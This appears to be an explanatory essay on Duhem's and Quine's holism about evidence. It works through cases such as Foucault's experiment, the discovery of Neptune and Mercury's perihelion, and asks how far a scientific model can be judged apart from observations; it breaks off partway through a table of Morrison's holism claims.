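# Quine's holism and the judgement of models: can a model be judged apart from the observations it explains?

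## Theories, models and the assumptions that connect them to observations

Holism about evidence is the view that evidence bears on groups of statements, not on single statements alone. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1908–2000) gave it its best-known form in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and philosophers of science have argued over it ever since. The view matters to anyone who has to judge a model. People build models of the weather, epidemics and the solar system to account for what they observe, but they may also want to know whether a model is good in itself, whatever observations happen to be available. If Quine was right, we cannot simply say that a model can be judged apart from the observations it explains.

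The difficulty turns up in ordinary life, as when a motorcycle will not start. The owner suspects a worn-out spark plug and fits a new one, but the engine still does not start. The owner will reject the spark-plug explanation only if they also believe that the new plug works, that there is petrol in the tank and that nothing else has broken. An owner who remembers that the new plug came out of a box of doubtful spares may well keep the explanation and try another plug. Two owners can therefore reach different verdicts from the same observation because they believe different things about the box.

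A *theory* is a body of general statements about how some part of the world works, such as Newton's laws of motion together with his law of gravitation. A *model* is a set of assumptions about some part of the world from which, with other assumptions, one can derive what to expect to observe. Newton's laws plus a list of the planets, with their masses and their positions on a given night, make a model of the solar system. The owner's idea about the plug is a very small model of an engine. An *auxiliary assumption* is a further belief, about instruments, conditions or other objects, needed to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. The belief that there is petrol in the tank is an example. The philosopher Donald Gillies (1995) gives a workable test for *observation* in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*: a statement reports an observation if people can provisionally agree, by looking or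 experimenting, whether it is true. The agreement is provisional because people can make mistakes, such as misreading a dial.

A model can also be good in different ways that are easy to confuse. *Fit* is how closely the model matches the data already collected. *Support* is how strongly the available evidence favours the model, and it rises and falls as evidence comes in. *Closeness to the truth* is how accurately the model describes the world, which new evidence does not change. The old plug either was or was not worn out before anyone opened the toolbox. When the engine stays silent, the idea that the plug was worn out loses support, at least for one owner, but the condition of the old plug does not change.

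### Duhem's argument

Quine credited the central idea to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science. *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of Duhem's 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, uses a four-step argument to describe what a physicist learns when a prediction fails.

1. The hypothesis under test, H, does not imply the observation O by itself. H and the auxiliary assumptions A imply it together: if H and A, then O.
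2. O does not occur.
3. So H and A are not both true. The group contains at least one false statement.
4. Nothing in the first three steps identifies which statement that is.

Nobody disputes the argument's logic, but it depends on the first step, because if H alone implied O, the failure of O would refute H. The general form of the first step is the *prediction thesis*, that only a group of statements, never a single hypothesis, implies an observation. The general form of the fourth step is the *falsification thesis*, that when a prediction fails, logic alone does not settle which statement in the group is false. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, calls these separability and falsifiability, and argues from Duhem's own summary of his work that Duhem defended only the prediction thesis directly. Duhem took the falsification thesis to follow from it.

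Duhem's defence rests on how physicists do experiments. A physicist handles an apparatus of glass and metal but reasons about an idealised one, in which a needle's position stands for an electric current and the height of a column of mercury for a pressure. Only theory justifies inferring the current from the needle's position. Without theory, therefore, a physicist would have no readings with which to test a hypothesis.

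The group of assumptions soon grows large. Gillies points out that even Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation together don't imply where anyone will see a planet. An astronomer has to add further assumptions, such as that no other forces act on the planets and that the planets attract one another only weakly compared with the Sun. Duhem would add assumptions about the optics of the telescope and the bending of light in the atmosphere. Gillies allows exceptions, such as Kepler's first law, under which each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He thinks that enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute this law by itself. But astronomers see a planet as a point of light in some direction from a moving Earth, and they have to calculate its position in space. The observations can refute Kepler's law by itself only if everyone has agreed not to question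 those calculations.

One of Duhem's examples shows how specific the alternatives can be. F. E. Neumann held that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener predicted from this that a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He found none and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average *kinetic* energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness measures the average *potential* energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with Wiener's result.

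### Why Foucault's experiment was not crucial

Duhem's most famous case concerns the nature of light. Newton's emission theory held that light consists of tiny projectiles, which transparent bodies attract at very short range. The theory implies that the refractive index between two media equals the speed of light in the medium it enters divided by its speed in the medium it leaves. Light bends towards the perpendicular when it passes from air into water, so according to the theory it must travel faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied that light travels more slowly in water.

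In December 1838 the French physicist François Arago told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that comparing the speeds of light in air and water would decide unambiguously between the theories. Léon Foucault made the comparison with a rotating mirror in April 1850 and found that light travels more slowly in water. Morizot (2023) observes in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique* that Foucault's conclusion was more guarded than Arago's promise. Foucault declared the *system* of emission incompatible with the facts.

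Duhem put great weight on the word "system". He was attacking the idea of a crucial experiment, one that refutes one of two hypotheses for good and thereby establishes the other. He denied on two grounds that Foucault's experiment had done this. First, the prediction that light travels faster in water than in air came from the projectile hypothesis together with assumptions about how water acts on projectiles, and the error might lie in those assumptions. Second, even if the projectile hypothesis were the only doubtful member of the group, so that the experiment did refute it, the wave hypothesis would not follow, because both hypotheses could be false. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other is true, but in physics somebody may think of a third hypothesis. James Clerk Maxwell did so when he showed that light might be a periodic electrical disturbance.

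Morizot adds historical evidence for the first of these grounds. Between 1637 and 1801 there were four main views of what light is, and each had at least two defenders who disagreed about whether light is faster in air or in water. René Descartes, for instance, regarded light as a pressure passed along through a tightly packed medium, and held that it passes more easily through denser bodies. He had written this in a notebook by about 1621, probably before he had the law of refraction, though his readers later supposed that the law had forced him to this conclusion. An assumption about how light and matter interact usually determined an author's prediction.

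So the claim that light consists of particles did not by itself imply a speed in water. A separate question is whether anyone in 1850 could have built a particle theory in which light slowed down in water and which also explained everything then known about diffraction and polarisation. Duhem thought that physicists "would undoubtedly have succeeded" if they had cared to try. He gave no such theory, and his arguments did not justify "undoubtedly", but his denial that the experiment was crucial does not depend on the claim that they would have succeeded.

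### Uranus and Mercury

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found a planet departing from the path they had predicted using Newton's theory and the accepted auxiliary assumptions. The two discrepancies looked similar but were resolved in opposite ways.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it several times as a star. When Alexis Bouvard drew up tables of its motion in 1821, he could not reconcile those old sightings with the modern ones, so he dropped the old ones. His tables fit the remaining data tolerably, but the planet soon drifted from its predicted positions. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, put the error in longitude at about half a minute of arc by 1832 (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), and their computer simulation of Neptune's pull agrees. The English mathematician John Couch Adams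 reported in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* (1847) that by 1846 the error exceeded two minutes, about a fifteenth of the apparent width of the full Moon, and was growing fast.

Astronomers considered several explanations for why Uranus departed from its predicted positions. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists inaccurate old observations, a comet that had struck Uranus, a resisting medium, a massive unseen moon, a law of gravitation that changes far from the Sun, and an unknown planet. Further data counted against some of these. For example, once the newest observations also departed from the tables, careless eighteenth-century observers could not explain the whole discrepancy. Adams resisted changing the law of gravitation for a different kind of reason, writing that it was "too firmly established" for anyone to change it until every other hypothesis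 had failed. This was a sensible judgement, but he could not have deduced it from the positions of Uranus.

Adams and, independently, Urbain Le Verrier in Paris therefore changed the auxiliary assumption about the number of planets. Without a new planet, the theory misplaced Uranus by 66.6 seconds of arc (1/3600 of a degree each) in 1840, even after various corrections. Adams's *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus* (1846) added a planet about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, which cut the errors between the 1770s and 1840 to a few seconds. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, in Berlin, pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told them to and found Neptune about one degree from the predicted place.

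Adams and Le Verrier both began by assuming a distance for the new planet from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that Neptune turned out not to follow. Krajnović gives Le Verrier's predicted planet an average distance from the Sun of about 36 times the Earth's and a period of 217 years; the true figures are about 30 and 165. The prediction worked because the calculated orbit happened to run close to the real one in the 1840s. Perhaps the most celebrated prediction in astronomy therefore relied on a false assumption. Duhem's argument concerns failed predictions, but a successful prediction does not show that every assumption behind it is true either.

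Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) gives the observed movement as 5600 seconds of arc per century and the Newtonian prediction as 5557. The unexplained difference is 43 seconds per century, or less than an eightieth of a degree. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts that Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859 as 38 seconds, and that Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882.

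Le Verrier tried what had worked before and proposed an unseen planet, or a belt of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer announced a sighting the same year, and the press named the planet Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed the planet's existence. According to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), a single planet that produced the whole effect would need 1.6 times the mass of Mercury, and people might have seen it in antiquity. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravitation with general relativity, which yields an advance of 42.89 seconds per century with no extra planet. Newcomb's 1898 measurement, which Gillies quotes, was 41.24 seconds, plus or minus 2.09.

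The size of the two errors did not show whether Newton's law or another assumption was wrong. The law survived Uranus's drift of more than two arcminutes from its tables within 25 years, but not the smaller error in Mercury's perihelion, which was well under one arcminute per century.

### Good sense, and how far the argument reaches

Duhem thought that a physicist's response to a failed prediction could be unreasonable even when it was logically permissible. He imagined two physicists facing the same failure. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections, while the other replaces an essential assumption. If both restore agreement with experiment, neither can accuse the other of being illogical, but one may still be unreasonable, either for abandoning a good theory over a detail or for endlessly repairing a bad one. Duhem called the ability to tell the difference *good sense*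 (*le bon sens*). It lies outside logic but within reason, as Ariew stresses, and is closer to intuition than to deduction. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years modifying the emission theory to fit new results, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not compel Biot to do so, but that he would have lacked good sense had he held out longer.

Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that it does not strike everyone at the same time, and that vanity clouds it. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from the state of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it. The motorcycle owner is nearer to the watchmaker, because he can try the plug in another engine that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* argues that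 the cases of Neptune and Vulcan show how little good sense can offer. Le Verrier used the same judgement to predict both planets, but Vulcan does not exist.

That is fair, but Duhem claimed only that such disputes end eventually, and this one did, after 56 years. Gillies accepts Duhem's idea of good sense but treats it more as a problem for further study than as a solution. He also notes that Duhem, despite having written that the law of gravitation was provisional, denounced relativity in 1915 as an offence against common sense.

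Duhem limited his argument to physics. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry movement and the back roots carry sensation can cut a front root and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling. Seeing whether a leg moves requires no theory of instruments. But Duhem himself weakened the contrast by remarking that physiologists also use thermometers and galvanometers, and so assume the physics behind them. Most later philosophers have dropped the restriction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a biologist testing what a gene does has to assume a great deal about what genes are and what the other genes are doing. Gillies still limits the argument, but to the more theoretical hypotheses that observation cannot refute directly. He finds both these and directly refutable hypotheses in physics and in physiology. Quine extends the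 argument to every statement anyone believes, including those of mathematics and logic, and allows the group of statements under test to expand to the whole of science.

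## Quine's argument, premise by premise

Quine reached holism by asking what gives a statement its meaning, whereas Duhem began with what physicists do in a laboratory. Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world comes from sense experience. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked two beliefs that he thought modern empiricists held without good reason. The first is that a sharp line separates *analytic* statements, which are true because of what their words mean, from *synthetic* statements, which are true because of how the world is. "No bachelor is married" is analytic, and "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is synthetic. The second is *reductionism*, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some construction out of terms for immediate experience. The first four of the essay's six sections deal with the analytic–synthetic line, and the last two contain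 the argument for holism.

### From single words to whole theories

Quine came to holism through the *verification theory of meaning*, on which a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it. The theory seemed to offer a way to defend the analytic–synthetic distinction. Two statements would mean the same if the same experiences counted for and against both, and an analytic statement would be the limiting case, confirmed whatever happens. This works only if particular experiences count for or against each statement on its own. Quine therefore asked how a single statement relates to experience.

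The simplest answer is that the statement reports the experience. Quine called this *radical reductionism*, the view that one can translate every meaningful statement into a statement about immediate experience. John Locke and David Hume held a version of it for single ideas, each of which had to come directly from sense experience or combine ideas that did. Quine thought this far too strict, and it is hard to see what sensation could correspond to a word like "if". Later philosophers required a translation only for each whole statement, not for each word. Quine credited this change to Bertrand Russell in the original essay and to Gottlob Frege in the reprinted version.

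Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, went furthest towards carrying out the translation, in his 1928 book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World"). He started with terms for sensory experience, plus logic and set theory, which gave him all of pure mathematics. With these he defined a surprising number of further sensory concepts. To go on to physical objects, he treated each point of space at each moment as four numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*) and proposed to assign sense qualities, such as colours, to these points. The assignment had to follow general rules, which Quine summed up as aiming for "the laziest world compatible with our experience".

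Quine objected that the rules give no way to translate the statement "quality *q* is at *x*, *y*, *z*, *t*". They assign truth values to all such statements together, so that the whole assignment does as well as possible, and those values change as experience grows. Suppose that a white wall looks pink at sunset. One could assign pink to the wall for ten minutes, or keep the wall white and attribute the pink to the light. The second choice gives the lazier world, because it also explains the pink pavement and the pink curtains. "White is at this point on the wall at seven o'clock" is then true, although nobody saw white there, because of the truth values given to the statements about the pavement, the curtains and the light. Nobody could write down a list of experiences equivalent to that one statement. Quine thought that Carnap had given a good simplified picture of what scientists do, but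 not a translation.

Carnap came to agree. Quine recounts in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) that by 1936 Carnap had replaced definitions with what he called reduction forms. A reduction form gives some sentences that are implied by a statement containing a new term, and some that imply such a statement. This limits what the new term can mean but doesn't provide a way to eliminate it.

Few empiricists after that expected a full translation, but Quine thought a weaker form of the second dogma had survived. On this view, each synthetic statement has its own range of possible experiences that would make it more likely to be true, and another that would make it less likely. Quine rejected this too. He proposed that our statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", an idea he said he drew from Carnap's own treatment of the physical world.

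### The argument in steps

Quine did not number his premises, but one can arrange the last two sections of the essay as follows.

1. If a single statement has a meaning of its own, that meaning consists in the experiences that would count for or against it.
2. Nobody can translate a statement about the physical world, taken alone, into statements about experience.
3. Translation fails because people settle the truth of such statements together, in whatever way best organises their experience as a whole.
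4. So when an experience conflicts with what people believe, they have to change something, but the experience leaves open which statements they change.
5. So experience counts for or against statements only as members of a group.
6. So nobody can sort true statements into those that owe their truth to meaning alone and those that owe it to particular experiences, and the analytic–synthetic line has no basis.

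Carnap's failure is good evidence for the second step, though one failure does not prove that the translation is impossible. The weak point is the move to the fifth step, because the second is about translation and the fifth is about evidence. Smoke from a chimney makes it more likely that somebody is at home, even though nobody could translate "somebody is at home" into statements about smoke. Quine would answer that the smoke is evidence only for someone who also believes that people light fires and that fires rarely start on their own. That is a good answer, but it is Duhem's argument and does not depend on the failure of translation. In 1951 Quine offered holism as a "countersuggestion" and gave little independent argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes this early account as "extremely sketchy".

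By 1969 Quine had reversed the argument and was using holism to explain why translation fails. He rejected a rival explanation, that each statement has its own implications for experience but they are too complicated to write down. He wrote that a typical statement about physical objects has no "fund of experiential implications it can call its own", whereas a substantial body of theory does have such implications. Here he appealed to Duhem by name, and from then on his holism depended mainly on the prediction thesis.

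### What "near the edge" means

Quine compared all our beliefs, from geography and history to atomic physics, mathematics and logic, with a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. He then compared them with a field of force whose boundary conditions are experience. (Boundary conditions are the values that a physicist fixes at the border of a region, and they limit what can happen inside it.) A conflict with experience at the edge forces adjustments in the interior. If someone changes one statement, they have to change others that are logically connected with it. These connections depend on the laws of logic, which Quine counted as further statements in the field and therefore open to revision in principle. But experience fixes so little of the interior that people have a wide choice about which statements to change. In a 1970 book, Quine and J. S. Ullian called the whole system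 a *web of belief*, and the name is still used.

Quine's edge consists of ordinary statements about physical objects, not statements about sensations. In his literal account, a statement is near the edge if particular experiences would lead people, in practice, to revise it and closely related statements and leave the rest alone. Someone who walks the length of Elm Street and sees only timber houses will give up the belief that there are brick houses on it. They could decide that they had been hallucinating, but hardly anyone would. "There are no centaurs" is also near the edge, because people can easily imagine a sight that would make them drop it. The laws of physics and logic are further in, because no particular experience would lead people to revise them first.

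So "near the edge" describes a habit of revision. Quine called it no more than a "loose association" between some statements and some experiences. Adams followed such a habit when he looked for a new planet before he would consider changing the law of gravitation.

### Observation sentences and observation categoricals

A description of habits is too loose to settle exactly what a theory has to get right. In his later work Quine therefore replaced talk of experience with talk of *observation sentences*, which he defined in stages in the 1969 essay. He first defined them as sentences on which a person's verdict depends only on what is stimulating their senses at the time. But a verdict also depends on memory, because the person must have learned the language. So he allowed for whatever stored information a person needs to understand the sentence. Separating that information from the rest would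 have brought back the line between meaning and fact that he had rejected in 1951. His final version avoids the line by defining an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation.

Quine's examples of observation sentences in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990; German edition *Unterwegs zur Wahrheit*, 2020) include "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit". Witnesses must be able to agree or disagree on the spot, without further investigation. "There's milk in the refrigerator", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fails this test because someone not looking into the refrigerator answers from memory. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" fails for the same reason. The new definition is therefore narrower than the class of statements Quine had placed near the edge in 1951. Its borders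 are also fuzzy, since someone who has always been ready to say "That's a swan" may hesitate on first seeing a black one.

Quine had trouble with the phrase "the same stimulation" for some 35 years. Two people looking at a rabbit have different eyes and nerves, so they never receive exactly the same stimulation. He eventually required only that if an occasion disposes one witness to assent to a sentence, it also disposes the others to assent. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, he attributed this agreement to natural selection, which has given people similar standards for judging what resembles what.

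Observation sentences cannot test a theory by themselves. "It's raining" is true on some days and false on others, while the statements of a theory are true or false once and for all. A theory of the weather does not imply that it is raining, but it can imply that rain comes with something else. Quine called a general sentence of the form "whenever this, that", which joins two observation sentences, an *observation categorical*. Two of his examples are "When it snows, it's cold" and "When the sun rises, the birds sing". A scientist tests a categorical by bringing about the first situation, or waiting for it, and watching for the second. One sunrise without birdsong shows that the sentence about the birds is false, but no number of sunrises with birdsong rules out a later exception. For this reason Quine sided with Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute hypotheses but never confirm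 them. Late in life, however, Quine also wrote that he found "evidence of truth" in successful prediction, which is difficult to reconcile with Popper's view.

A classroom experiment on the hypothesis that metals expand when heated shows how a theory connects to an observation categorical. A teacher clamps a rod at one end, rests the other end against a pointer and puts a flame underneath. The observation categorical is "Whenever the flame is under the rod, the pointer moves." The hypothesis does not mention flames or pointers, so it implies the categorical only with the help of three auxiliary assumptions: the rod is metal, the flame heats the rod, and the pointer moves when the rod expands. The four statements together imply the categorical, but no three of them do. Adding an unrelated statement, such as one about Neptune, contributes nothing to the implication. Quine described a group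 of statements that is just large enough to imply an observable effect as having "critical semantic mass".

### The two theses and the grounds for them

In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh restates the prediction and falsification theses in terms of observation categoricals. The prediction thesis becomes the claim that only a group of theoretical sentences implies a categorical. The falsification thesis becomes the claim that when the categorical is false, logic alone does not show which sentence in the group is false. If the pointer stays still, for example, the rod may be painted ceramic or the pointer may be stuck. The prediction thesis has one trivial exception. Joining all four statements about the rod with "and" makes a single long sentence that does imply the categorical, but this does not help anyone test the short hypothesis about metals.

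Quine gave two grounds for the prediction thesis, and neither is a proof. One is scientific practice, as in the cases of Uranus and Mercury. The other is the way people learn language. Children pick up observation sentences by hearing them in the right circumstances, but they don't learn the language of science by deriving each new sentence from observation sentences. Quine argued that without such a derivation to retrace, nobody can reduce a theoretical sentence to observations.

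The thesis is therefore a claim about the languages people actually use for science. Quine accepted this when the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a language without holism would be possible. He replied that observation sentences already form a rudimentary one, but that he saw no hope of a holism-free science as powerful as ours.

The first ground is a generalisation from examples, and the best-known examples come from very theoretical parts of physics. The second would explain why the generalisation holds, but it is more speculative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Quine worked out in great detail how children learn observation sentences but wrote much less about how they learn other sentences. A critic could also object that how someone learned a sentence does not determine what it implies. Someone who learned "Metals expand when heated" from a textbook can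 derive the same predictions from it as someone who learned it from a blacksmith.

Even so, the prediction thesis has few opponents. Verhaegh observes that Elliott Sober, one of the main critics of Quine's holism, accepts it, and Morrison reports in *Evidential Holism* that Sober calls it an "unexceptional observation". Philosophers disagree about what follows from it. Morrison lists several controversial conclusions that philosophers have drawn partly from it, including that there is no analytic–synthetic distinction, that nobody can understand a sentence without understanding the whole language, and that all knowledge is empirical. None of these follows from the prediction thesis alone. For example, someone can accept that the hypothesis about metals needs three auxiliary assumptions without accepting any claim about the meaning of "bachelor".

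### Did Quine retreat from "the whole of science"?

In 1951 Quine wrote, "The unit of empirical significance is the whole of science." The experiment with the rod makes this hard to believe, since four statements were enough. Quine later seemed to agree, writing in 1975 that "modest chunks suffice" and in 1991 regretting his "needlessly strong statement of holism". Most commentators have concluded that he gave up an extreme holism for a moderate one.

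Verhaegh argues that Quine changed his emphasis but not his position. This argument depends on distinguishing three claims in Quine's 1951 essay. *Maximal inclusion* is the claim that every prediction involves the whole of science. *Universal revisability* is the weaker claim that any statement could be revised after some failed prediction, though not after every one. *Maximal integration* is the claim that all the sciences belong to a single system and do not have separate standards.

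Quine clearly kept the third claim. He granted that scientists can often revise one field without changing another, but he called this "a matter of practice rather than principle". The claim has consequences for mathematics. Quine wanted to judge proposed axioms of set theory by their simplicity, economy and naturalness, as scientists judge other theories. Penelope Maddy, a philosopher of mathematics, replied that mathematicians should answer only to mathematical standards. Her critics argued that people respect mathematics but not astrology largely because mathematics is so useful to science. If so, how mathematicians should proceed depends partly on the rest of science.

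Although Quine's later remarks about logic can look like an exception to universal revisability, Verhaegh argues that he still regarded logic as open to change, however strongly people resist changing it.

Verhaegh treats Quine's retractions of maximal inclusion as only apparent, because in each of three passages where Quine seems to withdraw the claim, he goes on to allow that it is true, or at least defensible, "in a legalistic sort of way" or as an "uninteresting legalism". Verhaegh's explanation is that four statements about a rod imply that the pointer will move, but only as long as everyone keeps the same logic and the same language. If the pointer didn't move, a teacher determined to keep all four statements could, as a last resort, revise the rules for using the words or the logic that connects the statements with the prediction. Quine could reject the two dogmas without maximal inclusion,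 because he needed only the claims that tests bear on groups of statements of some size and that any statement can belong to such a group.

This is convincing as an account of what Quine believed, but it is a weaker defence of maximal inclusion itself. Nobody needs a belief about the brick houses on Elm Street to work out what the pointer will do, although every prediction does depend on logic and language. The moderate version is also more useful to someone who has to judge a model, because it directs them to the assumptions behind a particular prediction, which they can at least begin to write down.

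### Simplicity and least disturbance

When the pointer stays still, logic allows the teacher to give up any of the four statements. Quine did not think these choices were equally reasonable. In 1951 he named two considerations that guide them, conservatism and simplicity, and in 1990 he described them as "the maximization of simplicity and the minimization of mutilation". His books contain different lists of such maxims, but Verhaegh notes that these two appear on all of them.

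Conservatism means disturbing as few existing beliefs as possible. The teacher will check for a stuck pointer before doubting that metals expand, because giving up that belief would also upset what people believe about railway lines, bridges and mercury thermometers. The same maxim explains why arithmetic seems so secure. People use arithmetic in almost every branch of knowledge, so they could not abandon it without rebuilding nearly everything else.

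Simplicity also mattered to Quine on a larger scale, which he explained by comparing science to the number system. The algebra of fractions does not determine how irrational numbers such as the square root of 2 behave, but mathematicians add the irrational numbers because the resulting system is smoother and more convenient. In the same way, Quine thought, people assume that there are physical objects, and physicists assume that there are atoms, because these assumptions make the laws of experience simpler. He even compared physical objects with Homer's gods. He believed only in the objects, but he held that, as assumptions for dealing with experience, the two differ only in how well they work. On this view, a theory's predictions have to match experience, and simplicity helps to determine almost everything else in the theory.

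The two maxims can conflict. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, which disturbed very little because it left Newton's law alone. Einstein's explanation needed no extra planet, but it disturbed a great deal because it replaced the theory of gravitation. Settling such a case by rule would require measuring how much each proposal disturbs and how simple it is, and then deciding how much disturbance a given gain in simplicity is worth. Quine wrote in 1995 that nobody knows a general way to measure either quantity, let alone to weigh one against the other. For this reason alone, he concluded, there is "no hope of a mechanical procedure for optimum hypothesizing". His view is close to Duhem's idea of good sense, although Quine said more about what a sensible person takes into account.

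Conservatism also makes the verdict depend on who is judging. Quine wrote that each person starts with a scientific heritage and adjusts it to fit a continuing stream of sensory stimulation, for reasons that are, "where rational, pragmatic". People who start with different beliefs can therefore follow the same maxim and make different revisions. The two motorcycle owners did so, although neither was careless and the model of the engine was the same for both.

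### Can anyone identify observations without theory?

All of this assumes that people can tell what they have observed before they settle which theory is right. In the 1950s and 1960s several philosophers denied this, arguing that observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that what people observe depends on the theories they already accept. N. R. Hanson gave the example of a physicist and a beginner looking at the same apparatus. The physicist sees an X-ray tube, and the beginner sees "a glass and metal instrument replete with wires" and screws. If Hanson was right, Quine's picture is in difficulty, because the edge of the field was supposed to be where something other than theory limits what people can believe. If reports of observation are themselves products of theory, supporters of rival theories may have no common reports to test them against.

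Quine replied in 1969 that what counts as an observation sentence depends on how wide a community one considers. "That's an X-ray tube" is an observation sentence among physicists, who all agree to it at a glance, but not among the general public. If the physicists disagree about whether something is an X-ray tube, they can turn to sentences about glass, wires and screws, on which a beginner would agree with them. At its widest, Quine argued, the community can include nearly everyone who speaks the language, which gives a standard that no longer depends on the choice of group.

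*Pursuit of Truth* contains a more relaxed version of the same reply. Chemists treat "The mixture has reached 180 °C" and "Hydrogen sulphide is escaping" as plain observations, and Quine had no objection. Scientists check their data only as far as they need to for informed colleagues to agree. They could insist on reports that any member of the public would confirm, but that would be perverse and would reduce most of their data to what the public can observe.

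The reply shows that people can usually find something to agree on, but not that what they agree on is free of theory. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a fake rabbit. Two people see the same convincing rabbit shape, but only one knows it is fake. Asked whether there is a rabbit, that person says no and the other says yes. Their verdicts depend on what they know as well as on what stimulates their senses, and something similar could happen with almost any sentence about the physical world. According to the entry, this complicates Quine's account without ruining it, because most apparent rabbits are rabbits. A later version of the entry accordingly describes observation sentences as only "largely" independent of the rest of the language.

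Quine's definition also doesn't distinguish what people need in order to understand a sentence from what the whole community happens to believe. If everyone in a community shares a mistaken theory, it can affect all their verdicts in the same way, and the test of agreement will not reveal it. Widening the community helps only if it adds someone who doesn't share the mistake.

Okasha's *Underdetermination, Holism and the Theory/Data Distinction* (2002) raises a further difficulty, which comes from holism itself. Some philosophers have argued that scientific theories are typically *underdetermined*, meaning that the evidence leaves more than one theory open. They have used this claim against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Okasha considers two objections to their argument. The first is that it conflicts with the holistic nature of confirmation,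 and the second is that it relies on an untenable division between theory and data. He thinks that its defenders have a plausible reply to each objection, but that the best reply to the first conflicts with the best reply to the second. He concludes that underdetermination threatens realism less than many people have thought.

If evidence bears only on groups of statements, a fair comparison of two theories has to include everything each theory needs to make predictions. In the extreme case, it has to compare two complete systems of belief. This can conflict with a defence of the division between theory and data that defines the data as whatever both sides accept. A complete system of belief includes its own reports of observation, and two such systems may have no reports in common, which would leave no data with which to compare them.

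Quine could answer that people with the same senses and the same language will go on agreeing about whether it is raining, whatever else they believe. That is very likely true, but it is a fact about people and holds only in most cases. In 1951 he had allowed that someone could keep a statement near the edge, against the evidence of their senses, by pleading hallucination. So on his view theory and data differ only in degree, and that difference does not guarantee that two complete systems of belief will have common ground.

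Most tests do not need such a guarantee, because the parties disagree about a few statements and agree on thousands of others. Wiener and Poincaré disagreed about whether the brightness of polarised light measures kinetic or potential energy. To argue about it, they needed to agree only that Wiener's arrangement of beams had produced no dark and light bands, which Poincaré accepted.

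## What it means to judge a model apart from observations

Wiener and Poincaré agreed about what had happened in the laboratory, but they could still disagree over what Neumann was claiming about polarised light, whether his hypothesis implied dark and light bands, how much the absence of bands counted against it, and whether it was true. Someone who asks whether a model is good "in itself" may be asking any of these questions, and Quine's holism affects them differently.

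### Four judgements about one model

In 1800 astronomers accepted a model of the solar system with seven planets moving under Newton's law of gravitation. The *content* of this model is what someone claims by putting it forward. An astronomer could understand the claim that there are seven planets without looking at the sky. Holism about evidence would make content depend on observations only if the meaning of a claim consisted in the observations that count for or against it, as the verification theory of meaning holds.

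The model's *predictions* depend on other beliefs, because of the prediction thesis, but not on later observations. Anyone could use Bouvard's tables of 1821 to calculate a planet's position for 1840, and the result would be the same however far off it proved to be. Earlier observations play a part, since astronomers take the planets' starting positions from them, but they enter the calculation as assumptions.

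*Support* depends on other beliefs as well as observations. If astronomers need auxiliary assumptions to work out what a model predicts, they also need them to decide how much a failed prediction counts against it. The errors in the tables were evidence against the seven-planet model only for someone who trusted the telescopes.

*Closeness to the truth* depends on neither. The seven-planet model lost most of its support between 1800 and 1846, but the number of planets stayed the same. Making truth depend on evidence would take a premise that holism does not include, for instance that a statement is true just when the available evidence supports it. The discovery of Neptune makes this premise hard to believe. It would mean that "there are only seven planets" was true in 1800 and became false in 1846. Yet Adams used Neptune's pull to explain errors in the position of Uranus from decades earlier,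 and a planet cannot pull on anything before it exists. A more careful version identifies truth with the support a claim would have if people had all the evidence they could ever get. Whether or not that is right, truth under this version would not change whenever somebody makes a new observation.

An astronomer in 1800 had to rely on evidence to estimate how close the model was to the truth, and the estimate would change as evidence came in. The model's actual closeness to the truth did not depend on that evidence, just as a patient's temperature does not depend on the thermometer a doctor uses to estimate it.

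### Six claims that go by the name of holism

Morrison separates six claims that philosophers often treat as one, and asks how someone could argue from one to the next. The table below simplifies their wording. Morrison's "underdetermination of falsification" is the falsification thesis of the earlier sections.

| Claim | Content | Follows from | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Only a group of statements implies an observation. | Scientific practice; how people learn language | (starting point) |
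| Confirmation | Experiments support or weaken groups, not single statements. | Prediction | Whatever makes a prediction is also what gains or loses support from the result. |
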